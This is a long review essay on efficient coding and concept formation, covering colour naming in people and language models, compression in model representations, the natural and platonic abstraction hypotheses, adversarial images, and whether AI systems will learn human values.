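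The *complexity* of a vocabulary is the mutual information between the speaker's idea and the word. Its *accuracy* is the mutual information between the word and the colour. An efficient vocabulary is a solution to the information bottleneck, where β sets the weight of accuracy relative to complexity.

Suppose four equally common colours are evenly spaced round a circle. For each colour, the speaker assigns 80 per cent probability to that colour and 10 per cent to each of its neighbours. Two words that each cover a pair of neighbouring colours have a complexity of 1 bit and an accuracy of 0.53 bits. If each word instead covers two opposite colours, the complexity is still 1 bit but the accuracy drops to 0.28 bits. Efficient colour words should therefore cover neighbouring colours, as real ones do.

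As β rises above 1, a single category covering every colour splits into more and more categories, until each colour chip has its own name. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) notes that this sequence roughly matches the order in which Brent Berlin and Paul Kay say languages acquire colour terms.

For each language, Zaslavsky and her co-authors found the β at which it came closest to the limit. On average, a language conveyed only 0.18 bits less than the best vocabulary of the same complexity. Under an earlier theory, which measures complexity by the number of common colour terms, the gap was 0.70 bits. Each language's categories also resembled those of its optimal counterpart. On a scale where 0 means identical, the average distance between them was 0.18, compared with 0.47 for the earlier theory. The researchers adjusted only β for each language,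 so they could not have moved individual category boundaries to improve the fit.

The calculation also requires an estimate of how often people talk about each colour, which Zaslavsky and colleagues derived from the naming data. To check for overfitting, they made the estimate from four-fifths of the languages and tested it on the rest. It worked on those too, but it still came from colour naming rather than from an independent count of what people need to mention. The theory also takes human colour vision as given. It doesn't predict β, so it can't predict how many colour words a language will have, but once the number of bits is fixed, it predicts where the boundaries between them fall.

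The 2019 paper applied the same model to names for animals and household objects, again with some success. People's categories therefore look like efficient codes in several domains, as long as the calculation starts from what people perceive.

### Language models name colours

A 2025 workshop paper, *Culturally transmitted color categories in LLMs reflect a learning bias*, gave the colour-naming task to two language models. The full study, *Evolution and compression in LLMs* (Imel and Zaslavsky, 2025), covers 39 models from six families. Each model received one chip at a time, usually as its red, green and blue (RGB) values, and had to pick one of 14 English colour words.

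Google's Gemini 2.0 and the largest version of Gemma 3 divided colours almost as English speakers do, although no model matched them exactly. Many others, including Llama 3.3 70B, divided colours more coarsely than English does. A few models had categories that resembled those of languages in the World Color Survey more than those of English. For example, Olmo 2 32B's categories resembled those of Mayoruna, an Amazonian language that is unlikely to have made up much of the model's training text.

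Olmo's developers published versions from different points in training. The model's agreement with English colour naming rose only slightly over the first six trillion tokens, then jumped within 1,000 steps of a second stage that used selected text, including examples of instructions and answers. It also named colours better when the prompt labelled the numbers as RGB. The model may therefore have learned a good deal about colour words before it could use that knowledge to answer the question, which would be another case of information being present before it is usable.

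Even the best models did much worse when Imel and Zaslavsky gave them CIELAB coordinates instead of RGB, although CIELAB better reflects human perception. Imel and Zaslavsky see this as a real difference between how models and people represent colour. A simpler explanation is that models have had more exposure to RGB codes, which are far more common than CIELAB ones on web pages.

### Made-up colour words

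A model could do well on this test by copying English usage. To find out whether models have a bias of their own, Imel and Zaslavsky used a method from research on cultural evolution, in which each learner is taught from the previous learner's answers. They began by assigning made-up words such as "tovo" and "feglu" to colours at random, with six examples per word. The model saw the examples as lists of numbers called "features", with no mention of colour, and then labelled all 330 chips. A random sample of its labels became the examples for the next round, and this was repeated for up to 13 rounds.

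Because the examples cover only a small part of the colour space, the model has to label the rest itself, and its own tendencies build up from round to round. In theory, if all the learners in such a chain are Bayesian with the same prior expectations, their final languages depend on those expectations and not on the starting labels.

Four large models came close to the efficiency limit after about four rounds, much as people had in a 2013 experiment by Xu, Dowman and Griffiths. But efficiency in this sense is easy to achieve, because a vocabulary with a single word for all colours has zero complexity and zero accuracy and so lies exactly on the limit. When Imel and Zaslavsky tested four smaller models, 19 of 20 chains ended with a single word.

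Whether a model kept several categories, and whether they resembled human ones, is therefore more informative. Only Gemini produced systems across the whole range of complexity found in human languages. Gemma, Llama and Qwen ended up with systems at the simple end of that range. In the hardest version, with 14 words and 84 examples, these three often failed to repeat labels they had just seen, so their problem may have been too little memory for the task rather than the lack of the bias. All four models are now well behind the best available, and newer ones could do better.

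Two controls support the result for Gemini. Imel and Zaslavsky shifted its final categories along the range of hues while keeping their shapes, and the shifted categories were less efficient and less like those of human languages. Gemini also did better than a rule that gives each chip the label of the nearest example in RGB, whereas the other three did worse than this rule on the 14-word version. Gemini's categories were therefore more than compact groups of similar RGB values.

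Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that Gemini has a human-like bias towards efficiency and is not just imitating its training data. I expect the first claim to hold up better than the second.

People often write colours as three numbers between 0 and 1, so Gemini may have recognised the numbers as colours. The boundaries of English colour words could then have shaped how it used the made-up words.

A further experiment makes this more plausible. Imel and Zaslavsky repeated the procedure with circles that varied in size and in the angle of a line inside them. Gemini had trouble when it received the size and angle as numbers, but it formed compact categories when they switched to pictures. They explain that probably no text online connects such numbers with what the circles look like. By the same reasoning, Gemini probably learned from text what RGB numbers look like. They leave open where the bias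 comes from.

### Robins, squashes and plasters

Psychologists have no map of birds or furniture as good as the one for colours, but they do have ratings of how good an example each item is of its category. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) collected these ratings for 1,049 items in 34 categories from experiments that Eleanor Rosch, Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg published in the 1970s. Participants rated oranges as typical fruit and dresses as typical clothing, but rated squash as atypical fruit and sticking plasters as very atypical clothing.

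Shani and colleagues took the vectors for these words from more than 40 models and grouped them with *k-means*, which divides points into a chosen number of compact clusters. They compared the clusters with the human categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Scores averaged about 0.45 for the models' input layers and 0.55 for each model's best layer, so the models recovered the broad categories fairly well. However, the paper's appendix lists much lower input-layer scores for the separate datasets, below 0.3 for the language model BERT-large and close to zero for several Llama models. These scores are hard to reconcile with the averages, so the amount of agreement is uncertain.

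The models did worse on typicality. People rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, so if a model's vectors reflected the human ratings, "robin" would be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. At the input layer, the rank correlation between closeness and typicality was 0.25 to 0.38 for BERT-large, but mostly below 0.2 for models that predict the next word. The much simpler word2vec reached 0.35 to 0.44. The layers that separated the categories best were generally worse at typicality.

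BERT is an *encoder*, a model that learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. With 340 million parameters, it matched the human categories at least as well as next-word models 100 times its size did. Encoders kept their advantage when Shani and colleagues compared models with similar training data. They attribute this advantage to the training objective, which is reasonable, since a next-word model's vector for "robin" is useful mainly for predicting what comes after "robin".

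The study measured distances between vectors and did not ask the models any questions. Large models could store information about which birds are typical in another form and still answer questions about it correctly.

### Compression by the model's own distances

Shani and colleagues also report that models compress more efficiently than people. Their measure adds the cost of a set of categories C to the meaning it loses about the items X:

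L = I(X;C) + β × D.

The first term is the number of bits of information that an item's category gives about the item's identity. For eight items, this is 1 bit if they are divided into two groups of four, and 2 bits if they are divided into four pairs. The second term, D, is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its category. With β set to 1, the models' clusters had a lower L than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep less efficient categories that are better suited to flexible reasoning.

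The comparison heavily favoured this result. D depends on distances between the model's own vectors, and k-means looks for clusters that make those distances small. Suppose a model places "robin", "bat", "mouse" and "rat" at 0, 1, 4 and 5 on a line. K-means groups the robin with the bat and the mouse with the rat, which takes 1 bit and gives a D of 0.25, so L is 1.25. Separating the bird from the three mammals takes only 0.81 bits, but D is 2.17, so L is 2.98. The zoological grouping has a higher L because it relies on facts that aren't reflected in the positions on this line. If the distances were based on human judgments, it might well have the lower L.

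This also explains why human categories look nearly optimal in the colour studies but wasteful here. Zaslavsky and colleagues specified what the listener needs to know and measured accuracy on a map of human perception. Shani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no such target, and used compactness in the model's space instead. Their results are good evidence that human and model categories differ, but not that people compress less well than models.

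They found no relation between L and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but they compared only 13 models, which is too few to rule out a moderate relation.

### Compression for predicting text

Conklin and colleagues found that training first expands a model's representations and then compresses them. Their study had a definite target for prediction, the text that follows the input. But they could not calculate the true bottleneck limit for natural language because their calculation stopped converging for vocabularies of more than about 50,000 tokens. So they used a simpler bound, a straight line on which each bit kept about the input provides one bit about the output.

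No code can do better than this line, but the true limit may be well short of it. Suppose X is a fair coin toss and Y has the same result 90 per cent of the time. Storing X takes 1 bit and gives only 0.53 bits of information about Y, which is far from the line even though no code predicts Y better. A model close to the line must therefore be close to the true limit, but a model further away could be efficient or wasteful.

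The estimates use one to four tokens of preceding text and the same number of following tokens. Models came closer to the line with more context. Conklin and colleagues suggest that this is because longer stretches of preceding and following text have nearly the same statistics, so a model can't compress one without the other. The estimation method could also produce some of the effect. If almost every four-token sequence in the sample is unique, then the preceding and following sequences each correspond to a single set of activations, and the two estimates are equal regardless of what the model has learned. Some of the four-token estimates even crossed the line, which is impossible for the true values. Conklin and colleagues attribute this to sparse data and rely mainly on the shorter contexts.

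Open models from different families ended up near the same part of the line, but they differed in how much they compressed and in what information they kept. Across 47 models, closeness to the line had a correlation of 0.52 with average performance on six benchmarks. The correlation was 0.76 for *preference information*, the mutual information between a model's activations and a label for which of two answers human raters preferred. Because preference information predicted performance better than efficiency did, the results suggest that what a model keeps matters at least as much as how efficiently it keeps it.

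Raters often prefer the more accurate answer, so preference information may partly measure whether a model can recognise a correct answer. Preference information predicted how well models followed precise instructions (correlation 0.39), but closeness to the line did not. In the Llama family, training after the next-word stage increased preference information and barely changed the total information about the input. The results for older Gemma models were less clear.

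A model can therefore be close to optimal for predicting text and still have different categories from people. The bottleneck merges inputs that support the same predictions. Recipes that mention squash continue much like recipes that mention carrots, so grouping squash with vegetables could be efficient for a next-word model, even if a botanist would call it a fruit. People's typicality ratings also draw on appearance, taste and use, which affect a text predictor only as far as writers mention them.

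### Categories inherited from text

Where models and people do agree, the agreement is also hard to interpret, because text already contains human categories. Someone who writes "the red car" has divided up the colours before the model sees the sentence, and the model has to learn roughly where English speakers draw the line to predict the word "red". Its colour categories could match ours because any efficient learner would arrive at them, or because it copied the results of our compression.

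Language also seems to be organised in a way that makes it easy to predict. Futrell and Hahn (2025), in *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, measured this with *predictive information*, the mutual information between the past and future of a sequence. It is the least information about the past that a perfect predictor must store.

In one simulation, a language reported three independent coin tosses with three letters, followed by a gap. When each letter reported one coin, the predictive information was 2 bits, exactly the amount needed to track the position in a repeating cycle of four symbols. Assigning strings to outcomes arbitrarily raised it to 2.17 bits, because earlier letters then helped to predict later ones. When two of the coins were correlated strongly enough, the best language used a single two-letter "word" for the pair, with no part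 that stood for either coin alone.

Futrell and Hahn argue that real words follow this pattern. Fur, whiskers and four legs tend to occur together, so English expresses them all with "cat". Whether there is one cat or several is nearly independent of these properties, and English expresses it separately, with "-s". No language has one word for the heads of a cat and a dog and another for their bodies.

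To test the idea, they used people's ratings of how strongly English words involve each sense and part of the body. Within nouns, these properties were correlated with each other but were largely unrelated to whether the noun was singular or plural. The properties were also more strongly related within a word than between a verb and its object. This test covers only English and doesn't compare it with other possible vocabularies. They also tested the sounds of words in 61 languages, and in all of them the real words had lower predictive information than versions with the sounds scrambled.

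Futrell and Hahn suggest that language models succeed partly because language is structured to make next-token prediction relatively simple. If so, a language model learns from data in which people have already grouped correlated properties under one label. Finding those groups in the model is weak evidence that it would have discovered them from the world, as the natural abstraction hypothesis requires. This problem is worse for text than for speech because text names the categories that the theory is meant to predict.

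Language models' inheritance of human categories helps us predict which concepts they will represent. We could start with a dictionary and a count of how often people use each word, which is roughly how the frequency rule for Claude's features works. But the prediction would then depend on knowing human concepts in advance, and efficient coding would contribute only the cut-off for how common a concept must be for the model to represent it.

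Learners that have never read human text provide a better test of whether compression leads to human categories. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) describes simulations in which artificial learners used a colour vocabulary to communicate and passed it from one generation to the next. They developed efficient systems without any English to copy, which supports the idea that efficiency pressures can produce human-like colour words. However, the researchers still had to decide what the learners could perceive and what they needed to communicate.

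## Do different learners arrive at the same concepts?

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, a researcher's choices about what simulated learners perceive and communicate should matter less than they seem to, because the world favours certain concepts. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, divided the hypothesis into three claims in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). The first is that the world abstracts well, meaning that for most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system has. The second is that people's everyday concepts are these summaries. The third is that a wide variety of other learners will learn to use roughly the same ones.

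One of Wentworth's examples is a box of bouncing balls, a simple model of a gas. Any uncertainty about the balls' positions grows with each collision, until an observer knows almost nothing about where they are or how fast each one is moving. The observer can still know the quantities that stay constant, which are the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box. Physicists use these quantities to predict the pressure of a gas, so here the concepts humans use match the information that remains after many collisions.

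### A summary that every part reveals

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, made the idea precise. A *latent* is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. For a system with two parts, X₁ and X₂, a latent Λ is a *natural latent* if

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

and H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both close to zero. The equation, called mediation, means that someone who knows Λ can learn nothing more about one part by looking at the other. The condition on the entropies, called redundancy, means that either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

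Suppose a factory makes equal numbers of two kinds of loaded die. One kind lands on an even number 90 per cent of the time, and the other lands on an odd number 90 per cent of the time. Someone rolls one die in two batches. Once you know the kind of die, the first batch doesn't help predict the second, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy depends on the size of the batches. A single roll leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the kind of die, three rolls leave 0.14 bits, and nine rolls leave less than 0.005. The kind of die is therefore a good natural latent for two batches of nine rolls, but a poor one for two single rolls. The temperature of a gas is similar, since any reasonably large region lets you estimate it, and distant regions are nearly independent given its value.

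Wentworth and Lorell used this definition to ask when one learner's concepts will translate into another's. In their setup, two learners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latents, both of which must satisfy mediation. If Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latent determines it. Any information found in both X₁ and X₂ must also be in Bob's latent, because otherwise X₁ and X₂ would still share information once his latent is known. Bob's latent might include the die's colour and weight as well as its kind, but Alice could still work out the kind from it.

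They also proved that only natural latents guarantee a translation. Bob could use the complete record of either batch as his latent, since each record trivially satisfies mediation. So Alice can be sure of a translation only if each batch alone determines her latent, which is the redundancy condition.

The result also holds approximately. If Bob's latent satisfies mediation exactly, it leaves at most H(Λ | X₁) + H(Λ | X₂) bits of uncertainty about Alice's. This bound is less than 0.01 bits in the nine-roll example. Wentworth and Lorell worked through a harder case, a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, and asked whether heads or tails was more common in a batch of 1,000 flips. A second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer, mostly from coins that are nearly fair. The theorem gives a limit of about 0.12 bits.

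### When the best code stops depending on the learner

The definition of a natural latent includes no resource limit or purpose, but an efficient code depends on both. In the four-message example, the best categories changed completely when the code had to predict D instead of A.

Another difference is that an efficient code always exists, while a natural latent may not. An exact natural latent requires some property of X₁ that always equals some property of X₂. The two neighbouring image points with a correlation of 0.9 have no such property. Their best one-number code is the sum of the two brightnesses, but the sum fails the mediation condition badly because, given the sum, either brightness determines the other.

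When an exact natural latent exists, the two theories agree. The information bottleneck compresses X₁ while keeping information that predicts X₂. The two conditions imply that I(X₁;X₂) = H(Λ), so storing Λ takes H(Λ) bits and preserves all the information X₁ contains about X₂. Each stored bit provides one bit of prediction, which is the most any code can achieve. Λ is therefore the best code whenever the learner weights prediction more heavily than storage (β > 1). The learner still needs room for H(Λ) bits and a reason to predict X₂. Wentworth and Lorell argue similarly, but informally, that systems with limited bandwidth will often represent natural latents when they predict one part of the world from another.

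### What the theorems do not establish

Chan, Lang and Jenner reviewed Wentworth's research in *Natural Abstractions* (2023) and found that his theorems did not directly support several of his main claims. No theorem showed that any class of learners would adopt natural abstractions. The theorems also did not show that these abstractions are low-dimensional summaries, although the natural abstraction hypothesis depends on this.

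The theorems also did not show that natural abstractions are discrete. Any large piece of a spinning gear reveals its rotation speed and temperature, but also every weighted sum of the two. People use speed and temperature as concepts, but not most of the sums. If nothing in the mathematics singles out speed and temperature, different learners could settle on slightly different weighted sums.

Another problem is that the definitions depend on how someone divides the system into variables. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of two particles that are always on the same side of a line. Each particle's position reveals which side the other is on, so this information is redundant. But physicists could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, which removes the redundancy. The choice of variables also matters for efficient codes, since two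 neighbouring image points are correlated but their sum and difference are not.

They also objected that the early theorems concerned information that survives over infinite distances, while most useful concepts depend on information that does not. For example, the rotation of a gear matters to someone standing beside it but not to anyone in another galaxy. Information theory also ignores how hard computation is. If one learner stored a concept in encrypted form, another could have all the same information and still be unable to translate the concept in practice.

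The 2025 paper answers the objection about distance, because its theorems apply to any two finite parts and allow for approximation. It handles the choice of variables only by assuming that Alice and Bob make the same choice. The theorem also assumes that both learners' latents already account for everything the parts share. It shows that Alice's concept is somewhere in Bob's model, but not that Bob represents it separately or in a form he can use.

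Wentworth and Lorell point to how babies learn words as evidence that different people's concepts converge. Babies learn new words from only a handful of examples, and there are far too many possible meanings for this to work unless they have already narrowed them down to a few. This is a good argument about people, but it is much weaker evidence about AI systems, because babies have similar brains and senses to the adults who teach them. Chan, Lang and Jenner thought that most of the remaining questions needed experiments, and complained that there had been no major experiments nearly two years after Wentworth announced plans to test the hypothesis.

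### Agreement that comes from the learners

*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) argues that learners share concepts almost entirely because they have similar senses, environments, constraints and goals, and that changing any one of these can remove a shared concept. For example, a system with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept "blue".

The essay's main example is a game on a grid of 36 black or white squares. A player moves a cursor around the grid and can change the colour of the square under it. One player scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. With unlimited memory, this player could store a separate rule for each square and never need the concept "top half". If its program has to be short, it will probably group the squares into halves. A second player with the same limits scores points for a white rim and a black centre,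 so it will group the squares into "rim" and "centre" instead. Efficient coding predicts this, because the resource limit determines whether a player forms categories and the goal determines which ones.

In a reply to the essay, Wentworth agreed that learners need to share most of their environment, but not that they need similar goals or constraints. He said that finding learners that fail to converge because their goals and constraints differ would be one of the clearest ways to falsify his hypothesis. He did expect learners to need pressure to become capable at many kinds of task. He argued that similar senses matter less as capability grows. For example, people cannot see infrared light or radio waves, but both became useful concepts once science had advanced far enough. He said a system could manage without natural abstractions only by using enormously more computation or data.

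The grid is a weak counterexample because its squares start out in random colours. One square's colour gives no information about another's, so the grid has no natural latent for either player to find. The halves and the rim exist only in the scoring rules. Another reader pointed out that if both players shared one board, each would have a reason to learn the other's categories, because doing so would help it predict the other's moves.

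Wentworth's reply makes the hypothesis clearer but harder to test. If two systems fail to converge, a defender can always say that one was not general enough. The hypothesis needs an independent measure of generality before such a failure can count against it.

### Convergent evolution

The *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (May 2026) takes a position between these two. It compares concepts to the bodies of sharks and dolphins, which evolved separately but look alike because both animals need to swim fast. The similarity also depends on both having a spine, since squid hunt in the same seas without one and look very different. In the same way, learners should arrive at the same concepts when they have similar data, face similar pressures and have a limited range of workable solutions.

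The essay treats compression as the most universal of these pressures, since computation uses resources in every physical system. It therefore predicts that aliens would share arithmetic, geometry and rough ideas of objects and causes with us. Aliens of about our size would probably also have concepts such as "container" and "liquid". They would come to share "apple", "money" and "promise" if they studied Earth or learned from human data. On this view, an abstraction can be common to many learners and still disappear when the architecture, the data or the training method changes.

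One reader replied that the difference from natural abstractions was unclear. If learners only have to share the pressures to predict well and to save time and memory, then nearly all learners qualify, and the two hypotheses make almost the same predictions. The dispute is therefore partly about how many further conditions a concept needs, which probably varies between concepts. Edge filters appeared under four different objectives, which suggests that they need few conditions beyond natural images. A readable code for the last digit of a number emerged in a transformer but not in an LSTM trained on the same text.

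### Vision models and language models

The best-known argument for convergence is the *platonic representation hypothesis*. In 2024, Huh and colleagues argued that as neural networks grow and learn from more data, their representations approach a single shared model of reality, whether they learn from text, images or sound.

Their main test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures with the closest activations in a vision model. They then found the ten captions closest to that picture's caption in a language model's activations, and counted how many of those captions belonged to the ten pictures. They reported that the overlap was larger for more capable language models.

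*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some other measures of similarity rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. With a fixed number of samples, two sets of random vectors score as more similar when they have more dimensions. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, so a high score by chance is more likely. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which picture and recalculated the score. They then counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data usually produced.

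This changed the results for measures of overall structure. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one common measure. When similarity was measured by the overlap of nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are near each other but not on the distances between them. They called this the *Aristotelian representation hypothesis*.

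Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that even the agreement between vision and language models about which items are neighbours is coarse. In a set of 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1 per cent, and those of a car may include other vehicles because the set contains nothing closer. When they searched among 15 million pictures and captions, the overlap between a vision model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 13.5 per cent to 0.8 per cent, while pairs of vision models or pairs of language models still overlapped by 35 to 62 per cent. For a picture of a car, a vision model might find cars in the same pose, while a language model might find captions about the same make. When they counted the nearest 1 per cent instead of the nearest ten, the agreement between vision and language models barely changed as the collection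 grew.

Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the text does not fully explain the gap. Most of the agreement was in the strongest few patterns of variation. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the top three patterns in each model, the two models' sets of distances had a rank correlation of 0.75. Including the rest lowered it to 0.55. Efficient coding would lead us to expect this, at least roughly, since a limited learner should keep the strongest patterns whatever its other aims.

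More capable models may not close the gap. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, and the recent ones did not follow the upward trend when ability was measured by reasoning benchmarks. The trend partly continued on benchmarks of ordinary language prediction. Koepke and colleagues did not also improve the vision models, so a better vision model might still raise the agreement.

Other retests support a limited form of convergence. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision and language models share distinctions that match human judgments. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that agreement on relations between items grows with model size, but the trend weakens as the test requires closer agreement on distances. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) rank these tests from weakest to strongest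 and conclude that the platonic hypothesis is one of the strongest claims but is based on one of the weakest tests.

The strongest recent evidence in favour concerns how models use their representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds, for each word (or each class label, in an image classifier), the direction in a model's activations that most increases the model's tendency to produce it. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, mostly aligned the directions in vision models with those in language models. When the researchers added a rotated direction from a text-only model to a vision-language model's activations for one region of an image, the vision-language model named a different object there. This is much better evidence of a shared concept than overlapping neighbours. But the method starts from words and labels that people chose, so it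 cannot show whether the models would have formed the same categories without them.

### Networks, monkeys and architecture

Comparing networks with animals avoids part of this problem, because monkeys don't learn from captions. Chen and Bonner found that the dimensions shared by many vision networks match activity in the human visual cortex better than dimensions specific to one network. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) later compared 162 networks with different architectures, training objectives and data, taking 50 dimensions from each. The shared dimensions strongly predicted both activity in a late visual area of macaque monkeys and which objects people judge to be similar.

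This supports the claim that some visual concepts do not depend on human labels or on the details of a network. It is weaker evidence about very different learners, because monkeys, people and vision networks all receive images made by visible light, and the photographs given to the networks mostly show things that people thought worth photographing. A learner that relied on sonar or smell would be a stronger test.

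Architecture can affect which representations learners form, even when they have the same data and task. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) trained networks to predict what would happen next in five simulated control tasks, starting from different image models. The networks built on transformers moved towards a shared representation, while the one built on a ResNet, a convolutional network, did not. The convergent view would predict the convergence among the transformers, but a few simple simulations with one exception are limited evidence.

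### The apple and the toaster

Two models can also agree on ordinary data while representing different things. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores cannot show whether two models represent the same thing, because they measure only whether the representations vary together. For example, if every apple in a collection is round and smooth, one model could track shape and another texture, and their representations would look much the same.

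To make an *adversarial image*, an attacker calculates how each pixel affects a network's output, then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that favours a wrong answer. A typical input contains about 150,000 numbers, so changes too small for a person to notice can add up to a large effect. For example, people still see an apple in the altered picture, but the network classifies it as a toaster with high confidence. The *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* presents this as its main evidence that the network's concept of an apple only partly overlaps with ours. The two concepts agree on natural photographs, but someone searching for an image on which they differ can quickly find one.

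The essay also describes how Fort and colleagues tried to bring the concepts closer together. They trained classifiers on several versions of each image at different resolutions and required consistent answers across them. Attacks on these classifiers made changes that people could understand. One attack turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and reusing the white areas as snow. Another turned an elephant into a dinosaur by colouring it green and giving it spikes.

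The essay concludes that learners trained on internet images converge on human-like visual concepts, but only if something makes the learners consistent across scales. However, Zhang and colleagues later reported that attacks designed for this defence defeated it almost completely. The readable changes may therefore be only some of the errors an attacker could find. Fort's result still shows that training can make a network's concepts more like ours in some respects, but it is weak evidence that consistency across scales is enough.

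Adversarial images are evidence against the claim that current vision networks already have our concepts. They are weaker evidence against Wentworth's hypothesis, which concerns highly capable and general learners, because he could reply that an image classifier is too narrow to count. But if the classifier is too narrow, its agreement with people on ordinary photographs should not count as strong evidence for the hypothesis either.

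### Observations that would separate the two views

Both views predict that networks with similar data and architectures will agree, so finding more of this agreement would not help much to tell the two views apart. A better experiment would keep the environment the same and vary the learners' senses, goals and limits, without giving them human text or labels. If the natural view is right, the learners' concepts should become more alike as they grow more capable, whereas if concepts are merely convergent, some differences should persist however capable the learners become.

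Wentworth's original plan could make this a prediction. Researchers would simulate a physical system and calculate which information survives at a distance before training learners on it. In a simulated gas, for instance, they could reward one learner for predicting the pressure on a distant wall and another for following a single particle. Both views predict that the first will represent temperature. A third learner that has to perform many different tasks, none of which directly requires temperature, would be more revealing. The natural view predicts that it will represent temperature anyway, in a form it can use. The researchers would have to decide beforehand how many tasks it must master to count as general.

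Researchers could also train many learners on a spinning gear and check whether they represent its speed and temperature separately or in arbitrary combinations. A continuous range of combinations would count against the claim that natural abstractions are discrete. The test should examine how each learner represents the quantities, because a learner that stores two different combinations has all the information about both quantities but may not use either quantity as a concept.

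Finally, researchers could search for the inputs that most strongly activate a concept in one learner and show them to a capable learner of a different kind. If the concept is natural, the second learner should still recognise it in those inputs. If the two learners' concepts only overlap on ordinary data, the second learner should stop recognising it as the search gets stronger. This test is especially relevant to value learning, because a system that tries to maximise something will often seek out unusual cases.

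## Human values as a concept to be learned

A system's concept of human values can hold up in unusual cases only if the system has the concept in the first place. Many hopes for value learning rest on the idea that an AI system will acquire it while learning to predict people. The argument has five steps:

1. People's values help to predict what they do and write.
2. A learner with limited capacity will therefore represent those values.
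3. Its representation will match the human concept.
4. Researchers can find the representation inside the system.
5. They can make the system act on it.

Efficient coding applies to the first three steps at most, because it concerns which information a system keeps. It does not cover how to find that information or what the system will do with it. For example, a con artist can understand exactly what a victim values without wanting the victim to have it.

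### Why a predictor might represent values

Wentworth set out most of this argument in *Alignment By Default*. He pointed out that accurate prediction does not guarantee a usable concept. A simulation of every molecule in a person's body would predict whatever the person did, and it would contain the person's values, but nobody could easily locate them. The same is true of trees in a molecular simulation of a forest. Yet image networks often have a single unit or direction for trees. Wentworth's explanation is that networks lack the capacity to track molecules, so they keep only the information about a tree that matters at a distance. He expected networks to represent human values for the same reason, and gave a probability of about 70 per cent that many kinds of system trained for prediction would represent them in a simple form.

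Wentworth later said that the 70 per cent was for a different claim, that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and that the things people care about are natural abstractions. By then he had raised it to at least 85 per cent, but he was less certain that "human values" are themselves a natural abstraction. In episode 15 of the podcast AXRP, he gave his trousers, windows and trees as examples of things he cares about, as opposed to fluctuations in quantum fields. If a system shares these concepts, researchers can ignore the vast number of possible preferences about quantum fields. But a property developer and a conservationist can have the same concept of a tree and still disagree about whether to cut one down.

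Wentworth's main reason for doubt is that values differ between cultures. This matters because his definition of a natural latent requires that it can be learned from each part of a system. We can learn that people dislike pain by studying almost any group, but we may learn little about one society's ideas of duty to parents by studying another's.

It is also unclear which values a predictor needs to represent. In the discussion of Wentworth's essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, one reader argued that knowing what people would value after more thought makes it easier to predict their clumsy attempts to explain it, just as knowing the right answer to a maths problem makes it easier to predict students' mistakes. Another reader objected that people's choices often contradict the values they profess. The first replied that a good predictor would represent professed values too, because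 people use them to understand themselves. That is plausible, but the predictor would then have several concepts of human values instead of one. Training on text favours whichever affects text most, which is probably what people say they value.

AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a different objection there. He expects AI systems to share our concept of an electron, but perhaps not our concept of "easy to understand", because what is easy to understand depends on the mind. He thinks human values depend on our minds in the same way. One reader replied that we could learn what intelligent aliens value, or find easy, by studying them from the outside. I think this reply works for step 2, since human minds are part of what a language model has to predict. It is less reassuring about step 3, because a concept that depends on many details of human minds takes more information to specify, and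 a limited learner may keep only a rough version.

### Moral foundations in language models

Two studies from 2026 used moral foundations theory to look for moral concepts inside language models. This psychological theory holds that people's moral judgments draw on several distinct concerns, such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied seven models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. For each of five moral concerns, they took the average activations for short scenarios about it and subtracted the average for other scenarios. They then measured how far human-labelled Reddit posts lay along the resulting direction. Even before assistant training, all five directions separated relevant posts from comparison posts in every model, by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations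 at each model's best layer. If the scores follow a bell curve, the directions would rank a relevant post above a comparison post 55 to 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The models' concepts therefore match human labels, but only loosely.

Assistant training strengthened the separation for care in Llama 3.1 8B but weakened it for all five concerns in Qwen2.5 7B. Pushing a model's activations along one of these directions changed its answers to a moral questionnaire steadily and in the expected way in 68 of 70 cases. This is evidence that the models use the information in these directions, although answering a questionnaire is a narrow kind of behaviour.

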